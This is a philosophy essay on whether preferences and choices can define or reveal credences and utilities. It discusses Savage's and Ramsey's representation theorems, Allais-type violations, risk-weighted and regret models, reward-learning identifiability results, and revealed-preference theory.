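A defender of Zynda could recover some of this by comparing rain with sequences of coin tosses. "Ada thinks rain more likely than any six of the eight sequences" is a claim about order, and someone less confident of rain would disagree with her. But this works only for people who have opinions about enough coin sequences. Elliott questions the principle that only shared features are real. Adding lengths is meaningful on the metre scale even though the multiplying scale doesn't use addition. Similarly, how Ada's credences trade off against her utilities may show more about them than their order does.

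### Defining credence and justifying norms

Meacham and Weisberg distinguish two uses of premise 4. Some theorists use the theorems to say what credences and utilities are. Others use them to argue that rational people must have credences that obey the laws of probability and must maximise expected utility.

The second group reason that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences do so maximises expected utility. But the theorem shows only that we can represent such a person as maximising it. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the old malt whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole satisfy the axioms, we can represent him as a puritan who maximises expected utility. Without premise 4, we have no grounds for calling him irrational. Claiming only that people ought to act as if they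 maximised expected utility adds nothing to the requirement that their preferences satisfy the axioms.

Christensen tried to replace premise 4 with a norm: if you are more confident of one event than another, you ought to prefer to have a prize depend on it. Meacham and Weisberg answer with another function,

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, for p below 1.

This gives rain 3 and no rain −0.75. If those were Ada's credences, she would still be more confident of rain, so she would obey Christensen's norm by betting on it. His norm constrains only the order of her credences, so we can't use it to show that they ought to be probabilities. If we reply that f is just another format, we need an account like Elliott's of how f combines with utility.

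Their objections to the first use, defining credence and utility, are partly empirical, but several would apply even to people who never break an axiom. One, taken from Christensen, is that beliefs are closely connected to many things besides preference, including perception, memory and fear. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. It seems arbitrary to define belief by its connection with preference and ignore the rest.

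They also worry about desire. A dieter gives in to a craving and eats a cake, although he thinks he would be better off without it. We can always say that the cake had more utility for him at that moment. But if we count every impulse that moves him as part of his utility, utility becomes whatever remains of preference once we take away belief, and it no longer measures what he values.

If having credences just is having preferences that maximise expected utility, then nobody who has credences can fail to maximise it. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the advice to maximise expected utility becomes trivial. This objection seems weaker to me than the others, because a defender of Savage can keep the advice by stating it as a requirement that preferences satisfy the axioms. That requirement is not trivial, since people can fail to meet it.

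A theorist could avoid all these objections by stipulating that "credence" and "utility" are new technical terms for whatever the theorem supplies. Meacham and Weisberg ask why we should care about credence and utility in that sense. They apply Rudolf Carnap's test for replacing a vague concept with a precise one, which requires the new concept to be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the old one. The stipulated concepts are simple and precise, but they don't apply to anyone who breaks the axioms, as most of the people we ordinarily describe as believing and wanting things probably do.

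### The monk who prefers nothing

Lina Eriksson and Hájek gave a well-known counterexample in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who has credences but is indifferent between all options. He may be certain that the sun is up and unsure whether it will rain, without caring what he gets in either case.

If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, his preferences contain no information about his credences. Every outcome has the same utility c, so every act has expected utility c whatever probabilities we use, and every probability function fits his preferences equally well. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to him, because its postulate P5 requires that he prefer some outcome to another.

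Someone who uses the theorem only to interpret Ada can point out that she isn't like the monk. But someone who defines credence by preference has to conclude either that the monk has no credences or that nothing settles which ones he has. Neither seems right. And Ada could share all the monk's opinions about the weather and differ from him only in caring about getting wet. If his confidence doesn't consist in his preferences, it is hard to see why hers should.

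If the monk started to care about something, his new preferences would reveal his present credences only if those credences stayed the same while his desires changed. To know that they would, we need some other account of what his credences are.

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2021) defends the idea that preferences are central to understanding credence, and complains that philosophers often dismiss it out of hand. Whether the Zen monk example refutes the idea depends on how strict the connection between preferences and credence is supposed to be.

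### Interpretation, explanation and function

In *Betting on Theories* (1993), the philosopher Patrick Maher defended premise 4 by denying that there is a hidden fact that the representation could misdescribe. He regarded talk of a person's probabilities and utilities as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On his view, an attribution is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of those preferences, and better sense than any rival. If all of Ada's preferences maximise expected utility relative to p and u, then attributing p and u to her makes perfect sense of them.

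Maher can say that after the swap, Holmes still has his own credences and not Moriarty's, because we are interpreting Holmes's preferences. He has more trouble with rival interpretations that make equally good sense of the same preferences. Savage's method may represent Mr Smith as confident that his wife will survive her operation, when he actually expects her to die. The second interpretation makes better sense of him if we know the doctors have told him to expect the worst. But then we are judging whether his beliefs make sense given his evidence, as well as whether his preferences make sense given his beliefs. The monk is a problem too, since any credences at all make sense of his preferences.

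Premise 4 can also be treated as an inference to the best explanation, as Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. They concede that someone's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms yet have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might better match how she makes decisions. But they think the best explanation of her preferences is that she has roughly the beliefs and desires in the expected utility representation.

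This is a reasonable inference about Ada. If she consistently bets on thousands of coin sequences as we would expect of someone whose credence in rain is 0.8, it would be a strange coincidence if her real credence had nothing to do with it. But the explanation could be wrong. The inference also gives us no reason to think that her preferences constitute her beliefs, since it treats her beliefs as causes of her preferences. And in Mr Smith's case, the simplest representation is not the best explanation.

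Functional definitions are more ambitious. *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* (Cozic and Hill, 2015) examines the claim that the theorems define terms like "utility" and "subjective probability", drawing on philosophical theories of how theoretical terms get their meaning. One familiar theory defines a term by the role of the thing it names. A gene, for example, is whatever plays a certain role in inheritance. Credences and utilities would then be the states that combine, by the expected utility rule, to produce preferences. A uniqueness clause is useful here because such a definition works best if only one thing fits the role.

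Elliott uses the name "preference functionalism" for the broader view that we can characterise credences largely, if not entirely, in terms of preferences. He counts Savage, Maher, and Cozic and Hill among its supporters. The view allows credences to be inner states that we identify by the preferences they typically produce, rather than just patterns of preference.

Functionalists can use the word "typically" to answer the monk example. The monk's confidence that the sun is up is the kind of state that typically makes people who want to win bet that it is up, and he can be in that state even though he wants nothing. Similarly, a brake pedal is still a brake pedal if its cable is missing. But if we identify the monk's state by what it does in other people, we can no longer infer it from his own preferences. We need to know something else about him, such as what he has seen or what is happening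 in his brain.

Functionalists also have to decide what the role includes. Ada's credence in rain makes her take her umbrella, but it also rises when she sees dark clouds and makes her worry about the washing. If they leave out the effect of the clouds and the worry, they face Christensen's objection about cockroaches. If they include them, the definition is more plausible, but preferences are only part of it.

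### Starting from credences and utilities

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives from them which preferences a person ought to have, reversing the order of representation theorems. This is closer to how most people first understand expected utility, as a way to calculate which option to prefer.

He starts with cases where one act clearly dominates another, and extends them with cases where a person ought to be indifferent. If you ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then you ought to prefer A to C. Suppose Ada is going to toss a coin twice, and has a credence of 1/4 in each of the four sequences. She can have one of three bets on the same prize:

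| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | prize | prize | prize | nothing |
| Bet B | prize | prize | nothing | nothing |
| Bet C | nothing | nothing | prize | prize |

Bet A is at least as good as bet B in every state and better in one, so an agent ought to prefer A to B. If we accept that she ought to be indifferent between equally likely chances of the same prize, she ought to be indifferent between B and C. She ought then to prefer A to C, even though C does better if both tosses come up tails.

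Easwaran has to check that such chains never require Ada to prefer A to C and also C to A. Savage assumes that preferences are consistent and transitive, whereas Easwaran proves that the preferences he derives are. With some natural assumptions, his method yields all the preferences that expected utility theory does, and some others, because it can handle acts of infinite value. It may leave some pairs of acts unranked, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood, which might be too different to compare.

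One of Easwaran's reasons for this approach is that many philosophers think beliefs should be judged by whether they are true, not by how useful they are in action. Joyce has argued on those grounds, without mentioning preferences, that credences should be probabilities. Easwaran wants to start from credences justified in that way and explain why they should guide choice. On this approach, Jones makes a mistake when he pours away the whisky, because his preference doesn't fit what he believes and wants.

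Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view, and he doesn't say what makes it true that Ada's credence in rain is 0.8, which the interpretive argument was meant to explain. Meacham and Weisberg would leave that question to psychology. They regard credence and utility as refinements of the everyday ideas of confidence and desire, and think we need empirical work to find out what they are. So we can have a theory of rational preference without premise 4, but we then have to look elsewhere for an account of belief and desire.

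### Definition, evidence or constraint

We can keep premise 4 as a definition only if we don't expect it to capture ordinary belief and desire. An economist who wants to predict Ada's insurance purchases can stipulate that her "credence" in rain is the number that best summarises her bets. But the example of the monk shows that ordinary confidence differs from that number.

Premise 4 is more plausible as a claim about evidence. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished the problem of measuring credences and desires from the problem of justifying claims about what rational ones are like. A method of measurement doesn't have to define what it measures, and it can be useful without being exact. Ramsey himself thought that working out all the details of his theory would be like calculating "to seven places of decimals a result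 only valid to two". Ada's bets are good evidence that she thinks rain likely if we have reason to think that she roughly maximises expected utility, that she has no special attitude to risk, and that her prizes are worth the same to her in any weather, though we can't get all of those reasons from her bets.

The functional reply supports treating preferences as one constraint among several. Suppose Ada has just read a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain, and she trusts it. We can still fit her preferences by giving her a credence of 0.1 in rain and making all her prizes worth far more to her in the rain, but that credence doesn't fit what she has read. Lewis's principles of charity take account of this by requiring an interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the agent's history. Ada's preferences still rule out many combinations of belief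 and desire, such as a credence of 0.8 in rain together with complete indifference to getting wet. But we need her evidence as well as her choices to decide between the two explanations of why she takes her umbrella.

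## Agents whose choices break the axioms

Savage's theorem doesn't apply to anyone who breaks his postulates, and experiments suggest that most people do. If choices are to settle what these people want, we need either a theorem with weaker conditions or a reason to treat them as if they satisfied Savage's.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais introduced the best-known violation in 1953. Stefánsson gives a version with numbered tickets in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. The table uses his prizes but extends the first choice to all 100 tickets, as in the usual version. Ada chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D. In each case, an organiser draws one ticket at random.

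| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| B | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| C | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| D | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. B guarantees £2,400, and a chance of another £100 doesn't seem worth the risk of getting nothing. With either C or D, they will probably get nothing anyway, so a slightly higher risk seems worth taking for the larger prize.

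No utilities fit both preferences. Let £0 have utility 0, £2,500 have utility 1 and £2,400 have utility x. If Ada prefers B to A, then

x > 0.33 + 0.66x, so 0.34x > 0.33.

If she prefers C to D, then 0.33 > 0.34x. These can't both be true, whatever x is. The same contradiction arises whatever probabilities we give the tickets.

The pattern violates P2, which requires Ada to ignore anything that two options have in common. A and B give the same prize on tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. So if she prefers B to A, she should prefer D to C.

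Savage himself made the choices that violate his theory. Stefánsson reports that Savage came to see them as a mistake and, on reflection, revised his preferences. This is a good defence of P2 as a standard for making decisions, but it doesn't help an interpreter who wants to know what Savage wanted before he changed his mind. Before then, no credences and utilities fitted his preferences in the way the theorem requires.

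### Expected utility as a description of people

Meacham and Weisberg use the Allais choices to argue that a definition of desire based on expected utility misdescribes real minds. They also cite experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that suggest people often violate transitivity. Everyday behaviour raises similar doubts. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

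Even a person who maximises expected utility can have implausible utilities. Stefánsson describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose Ada would turn down a 50–50 bet to win $11 or lose $10 however rich she was. Expected utility theory can explain this only by the shape of her utility function, in which gaining $11 must add no more utility than losing $10 takes away. If each extra dollar is also worth no more to her than the one before, the eleventh dollar she gains is worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth-to-last dollar she already has.

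Repeating this argument at higher levels of wealth implies that the value of a dollar falls very quickly. The 220th dollar above Ada's present wealth is worth at most 3/20 as much to her as her last dollar, and the 880th at most 1/2,000 as much. By the same reasoning, someone who always refuses a 50–50 bet to win $105 or lose $100 must refuse any 50–50 bet that risks $2,000, however large the prize. It is much more likely that Ada dislikes small losses than that she hardly cares about an 880th extra dollar. Rabin suggested explaining such refusals with a theory on which losses matter more to people than equal gains.

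A defender of the definition could make the weaker claim that people approximately satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, no more complicated in kind, approximate people's preferences better. They also point out that the theorem was supposed to replace our vague ideas of belief and desire with precise ones, and an approximate fit can't do that.

The defender could retreat further and claim only that the theorem would describe our credences and utilities correctly if our preferences satisfied the axioms. Experiments neither contradict nor support this claim, and it doesn't rule out other decision rules or state-dependent utilities. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that we would have no bodily desires if we were perfect utilitarians. We have no evidence against that claim, but it would be foolish to base a theory of moral psychology on it.

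### Theorems with weaker conditions

Elliott replies that the general approach does not depend on expected utility. Economists have proved representation theorems for many other theories, often by weakening Savage's postulates to fit the experimental results. One is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, which Elliott counts among the most empirically successful models of decision-making. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by a "decision weight", which usually combines the agent's credence with her attitude to risk. Many such theories also allow credences that break the laws of probability.

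These theories are still too demanding for ordinary people. Elliott (2017) observes in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that they all imply that if one proposition necessitates another, the agent is at least as confident of the second as of the first. Someone who hasn't noticed the connection may be less confident of the second. Elliott's theorem drops this requirement.

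The theorem follows Ramsey's method, but the agent has to rank only outcomes and gambles with two outcomes. In one interpretation, she must also believe that each outcome implies the condition under which she gets it. For example, a gamble might give Ada a concert on a wet evening if it rains and a picnic on a dry evening if it doesn't, so she never has to imagine having the dry picnic when it rains.

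If an agent's preferences satisfy Elliott's axioms, they fix her credences, and her utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Her credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, and she must be equally confident of any two propositions that she believes are equivalent. There are few other restrictions on her credences. Suppose her best outcome has utility 1 and her worst has 0. She values a gamble that yields the best outcome if it rains, and the worst if not, at 0.75, but values a similar gamble on "rain or snow" at only 0.25. Her credences are then 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in rain or snow. Elliott's theorem allows for this mistake, though no probability function could represent it.

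The axiom that Elliott finds least plausible requires every gamble on rain to give the same credence in rain. Without it, Ada may value one gamble halfway between its two outcomes and another only a quarter of the way from the worse to the better. Her preferences then put her credence somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2. Elliott interprets this range as a limit on what her credence is likely to be. She might have a precise credence that she applies inconsistently, or she might have no precise credence. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) also proves a theorem with weak rationality assumptions that can be used to define or measure the subjective probabilities of partly irrational agents.

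Elliott's theorem answers part of Meacham and Weisberg's objection, because it is much more plausible that people roughly maximise expected utility in simple gambles than in every choice they could face. But the theorem doesn't explain the Allais choices, because option A has three possible prizes and the theorem covers only gambles with two. It also assumes that Ada is neutral about risk when she ranks these gambles. If she isn't, we have to consider what she would prefer if she were. Elliott allows such idealisations as long as they wouldn't significantly change her credences and utilities, but we can't check that without already knowing something about her credences and utilities.

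The interpreter also has to know in advance which propositions Ada has opinions about. Elliott accepts this limit, since he doesn't think preferences alone determine credences. He regards the theorem as a way to find out how much preferences contribute.

### Risk or regret

The desires we attribute to an agent also depend on which theorem we use. Zynda's alternative rule changed only the scale of Ada's credences, but rules that fit the Allais choices can attribute different desires to her.

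The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational to prefer B to A and C to D. In her theory, as well as credences and utilities, an agent has a function r for her attitude to risk. To value an option, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. With A, Ada has a 0.99 chance of getting at least £2,400 and a 0.33 chance of getting £2,500, so its value is

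r(0.99) × x + r(0.33) × (1 − x).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², Ada gives less weight to improvements she is unlikely to get, which makes her cautious. With x = 0.9, the values are about 0.893 for A and 0.9 for B, and about 0.109 for C and 0.104 for D. She therefore chooses B over A and C over D, which are the usual Allais choices.

We can also explain the choices without changing the rule. If Ada chooses A and ticket 1 comes up, she gets nothing and may regret giving up a certain £2,400. Stefánsson reports the view that if it is reasonable to take this regret into account, it should be part of the outcome. Suppose "£0 with regret" has utility −1, plain £0 has utility 0, and £2,400 has utility 0.95. The expected utility of A is then 0.01 × (−1) + 0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.95 = 0.947, which is less than the 0.95 from taking £2,400 for certain.

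| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is cautious about risk | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| Ada expects regret | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.330 | 0.323 |

Both accounts fit Ada's choices, but they differ on what she wants. On the regret account, she strongly wants to avoid a feeling that has no role in the other account. The utility of £2,400 also differs between the accounts, and we can't simply use 0.95 in both, because a cautious Ada with r(p) = p² would then prefer D to C. The regret account also needs a restriction on which feelings can count as part of an outcome, or we could explain away almost any violation of the axioms.

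The same problem arises with simpler bets. Stefánsson says that critics of expected utility imagine two people who both insist that every extra pound is worth the same to them. One accepts a 50–50 bet to win or lose £100, and the other refuses because she hates taking risks. Expected utility theory can represent her refusal only by making each extra pound worth less to her than the last. That representation may be enough to predict her choices, but we can't learn from it how much she values money.

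### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Even Buchak's theory restricts how an agent's desires lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens if we remove all such restrictions. They studied how machines could learn people's goals from their behaviour, but their theorem applies to agents in general.

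They divide an agent into a goal and a way of pursuing it. The goal is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The way of pursuing it is a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner therefore includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorem is that

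for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof is very short. One possible planner produces π from every reward function, so it produces π from R.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation can't help. They also assume that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, although a situation can include everything that has happened so far. Their result depends most on a third assumption, that any function from goals to policies counts as a planner. A natural objection to this is that an agent that would act the same way whatever its goal was isn't really pursuing a goal.

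But we can also construct rival explanations in which the goal makes a difference. Consider a chess player who loses nearly every game. He may want to win and play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it. To get from the first explanation to the second, we reverse both parts. If p is his original planner, let −p be the planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

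−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The two players make the same move in every position. If the policy covers everything the player does, it also includes frowning when he loses and saying he wanted to win, so we can't use this behaviour to tell the explanations apart either.

This matters to anyone who tries to help the player. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that whatever the helper does, the player's behaviour fits some goal under which the helper's choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

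### Preferring the simplest explanation

We can't use simplicity to decide whether a player who loses wants to win and plays badly, or wants to lose and is good at it. The first explanation is more natural, but the two are about equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding a minus sign to each part of the first explanation gives the second, and this takes very little extra code.

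Other explanations are simple but absurd:

- The player wants nothing, and his planner always produces these moves.
- He wants to make exactly these moves for their own sake, and always does what he wants most at that moment.
- He dislikes each move he makes more than any alternative, and always does what he wants least.

We can work out his moves from any explanation that fits by running its planner on its goal. So no explanation can be much simpler than a list of his moves in every position, compressed as far as possible. Each of the absurd explanations needs only that list and a few more lines of code, so they are all close to the simplest possible. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which steps like reversing a goal are short. We could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character, but that would build the answer into the language.

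Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than these. It has to separate a person's biases from her desires and measure how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Explaining what those people wanted requires working out how much of each price was due to the digits. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Slovic and Tversky found that people differed on which of the Allais choices were rational.

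Critics have objected that the shortest description of someone's behaviour may use her real goal and planner. If so, the absurd explanations contain the sensible one and can't be much simpler than it. This is a good reason to doubt the conjecture, but it doesn't help us choose between the natural explanation and the reversed one.

Another objection is that the argument would prove too much, because we could also reverse two parts of a theory in physics so that the changes cancelled out, yet simplicity is still a useful guide in physics. One answer is that someone who only wants predictions doesn't have to choose between two explanations that always predict the same behaviour. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict what they will do and attributing preferences to them in order to satisfy those preferences.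 A friend who wants to help the chess player needs to know whether the player wants to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer what an agent wants, we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The rule of maximising expected utility is a strong assumption of this kind, and Lewis's requirement that beliefs and desires be reasonable given the agent's history is another. Neither comes from observing the agent's choices, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a serious problem for the claim that choices alone constitute desires.

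### When we know how the agent chooses

Assuming a particular planner rules out most of these explanations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions remain possible when we know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. In their framework, each move from one situation to another has a reward, and later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, delaying a reward by one step makes it count for 90% as much.

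Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, changes the rewards without changing the best policy. We give each situation s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Ada walks to work and can stop at a café on the way. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the café and 0 everywhere else. She now gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for arriving at the café and an extra −5 for leaving it. If she leaves one step later, the loss counts for 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 when she decides whether to go in. The changes cancel out, so Ada takes the same route whether she likes arriving and dislikes leaving or doesn't care about the café.

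Skalse and colleagues also describe changes to the reward that leave an agent's choices the same only in a particular environment. If an action can lead to several results, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. We can also give any reward to a move that can't happen. For example, John can't turn a rotten egg into a good omelet, so nothing he does in his kitchen shows how much he would enjoy doing it.

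They point out that this ambiguity is often harmless. If the same policy is optimal under every reward function that fits the data, we can use any of those functions to choose it. So an observer who only wants to advise Ada on her route to work doesn't need to know how she feels about the café. But if she asked him whether to meet a friend there or somewhere else, a choice she had never faced, he might need to know whether she enjoys being there, and he couldn't learn that from her usual route.

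## Working out what an agent took itself to be choosing

The observer of Ada's route to work at least knew what she was choosing between, but real observers often don't. When they see someone's hand move towards a bowl, they have to decide what the person chose and what the person turned down before they can infer a preference. This problem arises in the step from choices to preferences.

### An apple or a banana

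In an example from Schwarz, someone can take an apple or a banana, and takes the apple. This choice alone doesn't establish that they prefer apples to bananas. They may have wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or the apple may have been on the left and they prefer to take whatever is on the left. They may even prefer an apple to a banana only on a Monday afternoon in Paris.

If we describe Ada's choice as "an apple rather than a banana", we assume that she doesn't care about her friend, the position of the fruit or the day of the week. If we include everything she might care about, the description has to mention the date, the place and what else was on offer. She will then never face the same option twice, and we can't compare her choices. For example, we can test whether her preferences are transitive only if an option she ranks below one thing is the same option she ranks above another.

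Hypothetical choices don't help here. We can't ask whether Ada would choose "an apple when the alternative is a banana" over a cherry, because that description would be false if she were offered a cherry instead of the banana.

Describing options finely can also make the axioms trivial. Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, considers circular preferences. Suppose Ada chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If an apple offered with a banana is a different option from an apple offered with a cherry, she hasn't violated transitivity. John Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Hausman observes that this requires a substantive theory of rationality. An interpreter who follows Broome has to decide what it makes sense to care about before finding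 out what Ada cares about.

In practice, people settle for something in between. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. She prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. Her flatmate knows she wasn't indifferent, because she would still have chosen each drink if he had misplaced it and she'd had to look for it. Her choices are consistent if he includes the meeting in his description of the options. To cover other mornings, he may also have to include how nice the tea is, whether the milk is running out, and whether she is trying to impress a visitor who drinks tea, which he can do because he knows her well.

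### A fixed list of goods

Economists usually avoid the problem by restricting what people can care about. In many of their models, people have preferences only over bundles of goods, such as two apples and a loaf of bread. An apple on Monday is then the same option as an apple on Tuesday, no matter what anyone else gets, so options recur and we can check whether someone's choices are consistent.

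Schwarz calls this kind of restriction localism. In its most extreme version, all that matters about an outcome is how much money the agent receives. Milder versions also count her social status or general well-being, but every version excludes which act produced the outcome and what else she could have chosen. A localist therefore can't explain the Allais choices by regret, because regret depends on what the person gave up.

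Schwarz objects that real people care about more than bundles of goods, so the utility functions economists give them are often wrong. If Ada leaves the banana for her friend every day, an economist will record a stable preference for apples. That preference fits her choices so far, but it gives the wrong prediction for the first day she eats alone. Schwarz thinks the restriction to bundles of goods has also caused a lot of confusion about what expected utility theory can and can't do. He considers it untenable for anyone who wants to know what an agent really desires, but says he knows of no good alternative.

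### Choices based on mistakes

Even if we knew everything Ada cared about, she could be wrong about what she was choosing. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Lukas Beck, 2024) repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. If we conclude that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, we will probably be wrong about what she does next.

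Hausman uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to make the same point. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She has only drunk a potion that simulates death, so he could still elope with her. He chooses death even though he prefers eloping. Hausman concludes that we can infer someone's preferences from her choices only if we make assumptions about her beliefs.

The argument also applies to hypothetical choices. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a device with a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red button that makes it leave. Even if we know what he wants, we can't predict which button he would press unless we know what he believes each one does. The revealed-preference principle is therefore false if "options" means whatever is actually available. Someone can prefer X to Y and still choose Y when X and Y are her only options, because she has mistaken one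 for the other. Her mistake needn't make her choices inconsistent. If Sam never discovers her mistake about the green paste, her choices may satisfy every axiom.

People can also be unaware that they have an option. Someone choosing where to have dinner may not have heard of most of the restaurants in town. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), economists commonly count every alternative in the world as an option, which would make all of those restaurants options for her. The paper proposes instead that options are mental representations of things the agent could do and takes to be feasible for her. One person may never consider studying medicine because she can't imagine herself as a doctor. Another can imagine it but thinks it is impossible for someone like her. If both become shop assistants, that doesn't show that they prefer working in a shop to practising medicine.

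Hausman says economists have paid little attention to the argument from belief because their models often assume that people's beliefs are true. An interpreter who hopes to derive beliefs from choices can't make that assumption. If she has to know what Ada believes before she can work out what Ada prefers, she needs some of the results of Savage's theorem before she can apply it.

### Thoma's two conditions

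In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) accepts that we have to take beliefs into account when we describe someone's options, but argues that we can still treat preferences as patterns of choice. Beck sets out her two conditions for describing options:

1. The description should be consistent with what the agent believes about the actions open to her and their consequences, provided that those beliefs are consistent with one another.
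2. The description should include any feature of the situation that she perceives and that affects her choices. A feature affects her choices if there are situations in which she would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present.

The first condition rules out describing Sam's choice as eating wasabi. The second requires the description of Thoma's flatmate's choice to mention her meeting, but not the colour of her mug if it never affects what she drinks. Thoma calls her position a limited mentalism, because it refers to what people believe but not to what motivates them. She also thinks economists already describe options roughly this way.

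Beck argues that the second condition reintroduces motives. We need to explain why the description should include the meeting but not the mug, and the straightforward explanation is that Thoma cares about being calm in meetings and doesn't care about mugs. But then the condition selects exactly the features that her motives respond to. Other philosophers had already proposed describing options by the features that an agent's preferences track, and Beck thinks Thoma's proposal differs from theirs only in wording.

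Thoma could reply that we can find out which features affect someone's choices without asking why they do, but the reason matters. Dark clouds affect whether Ada takes her umbrella, so the second condition requires us to include them in the description of her options. Her choice is then "carrying an umbrella under dark clouds", and we could explain it by saying that she enjoys doing that, whatever she thinks about rain. To leave the clouds out, we have to know that they matter to her only as a sign of rain, which is partly a fact about what she wants. This may not be a problem for an economist who only wants to predict when Ada will carry an umbrella, but it supports Beck's objection if the aim is to discover her desires.

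Schwarz questions the first condition. Suppose Ada knows that one of two cups contains water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which and picks up the petrol. Describing her options as "taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" seems consistent with her beliefs, since she knows that those are the options. But we would be wrong to conclude that she prefers petrol.

We could fix this by describing each cup as containing what she thinks it contains. That works only if she has a definite belief about each cup, and often people merely suspect something. In another of Schwarz's examples, the agent thinks that the apple might be made of wax. Let an apple have utility 10 for Ada, a banana 6 and a wax apple −2, and let c be her credence that the apple is wax. Reaching for it has an expected utility of

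(1 − c) × 10 + c × (−2) = 10 − 12c.

If an agent maximizes expected utility, she will reach for what looks like an apple only if doing so is worth more to her than the alternative, which has utility 6. A real apple has utility 10 for her and a wax one −2, and c is her probability that the apple is wax. Reaching for it then has expected utility 10 − 12c, which is more than 6 if c is below 1/3. If a wax apple had utility −10, she would reach for it only if c were below 1/5. So her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the apple is wax, and on how much she would mind. We can't describe what she reached for as simply "an apple" or "a wax apple".

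### Describing the act before the act function

Savage's theory has a way to represent this kind of uncertainty. We can treat reaching for the apple as an act function that gives Ada an apple if it is real and a wax apple if it isn't. Her doubts then show up in her credences about the two states, and we don't need a separate rule about beliefs. But somebody who watches her reach for the apple still has to know that this is the right act function. The table also includes one that doesn't match anything she can do:

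| | The apple is real | The apple is wax |
|---|---|---|
| Take the thing that looks like an apple | apple | wax apple |
| Take the banana | banana | banana |
| ? | apple | banana |

If the apple is real, Ada gets an apple in both the top row and the bottom row, so we can't use what she ends up with to decide which of these two act functions she chose. Schwarz proposes that we first describe the act in a way that is compatible with every state, and then use this description to work out what the act would lead to in each of them. "Taking an apple" is not compatible with the state where the only candidate is made of wax. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" is compatible with both states and yields the top row. No such description of anything Ada can do yields the bottom row.

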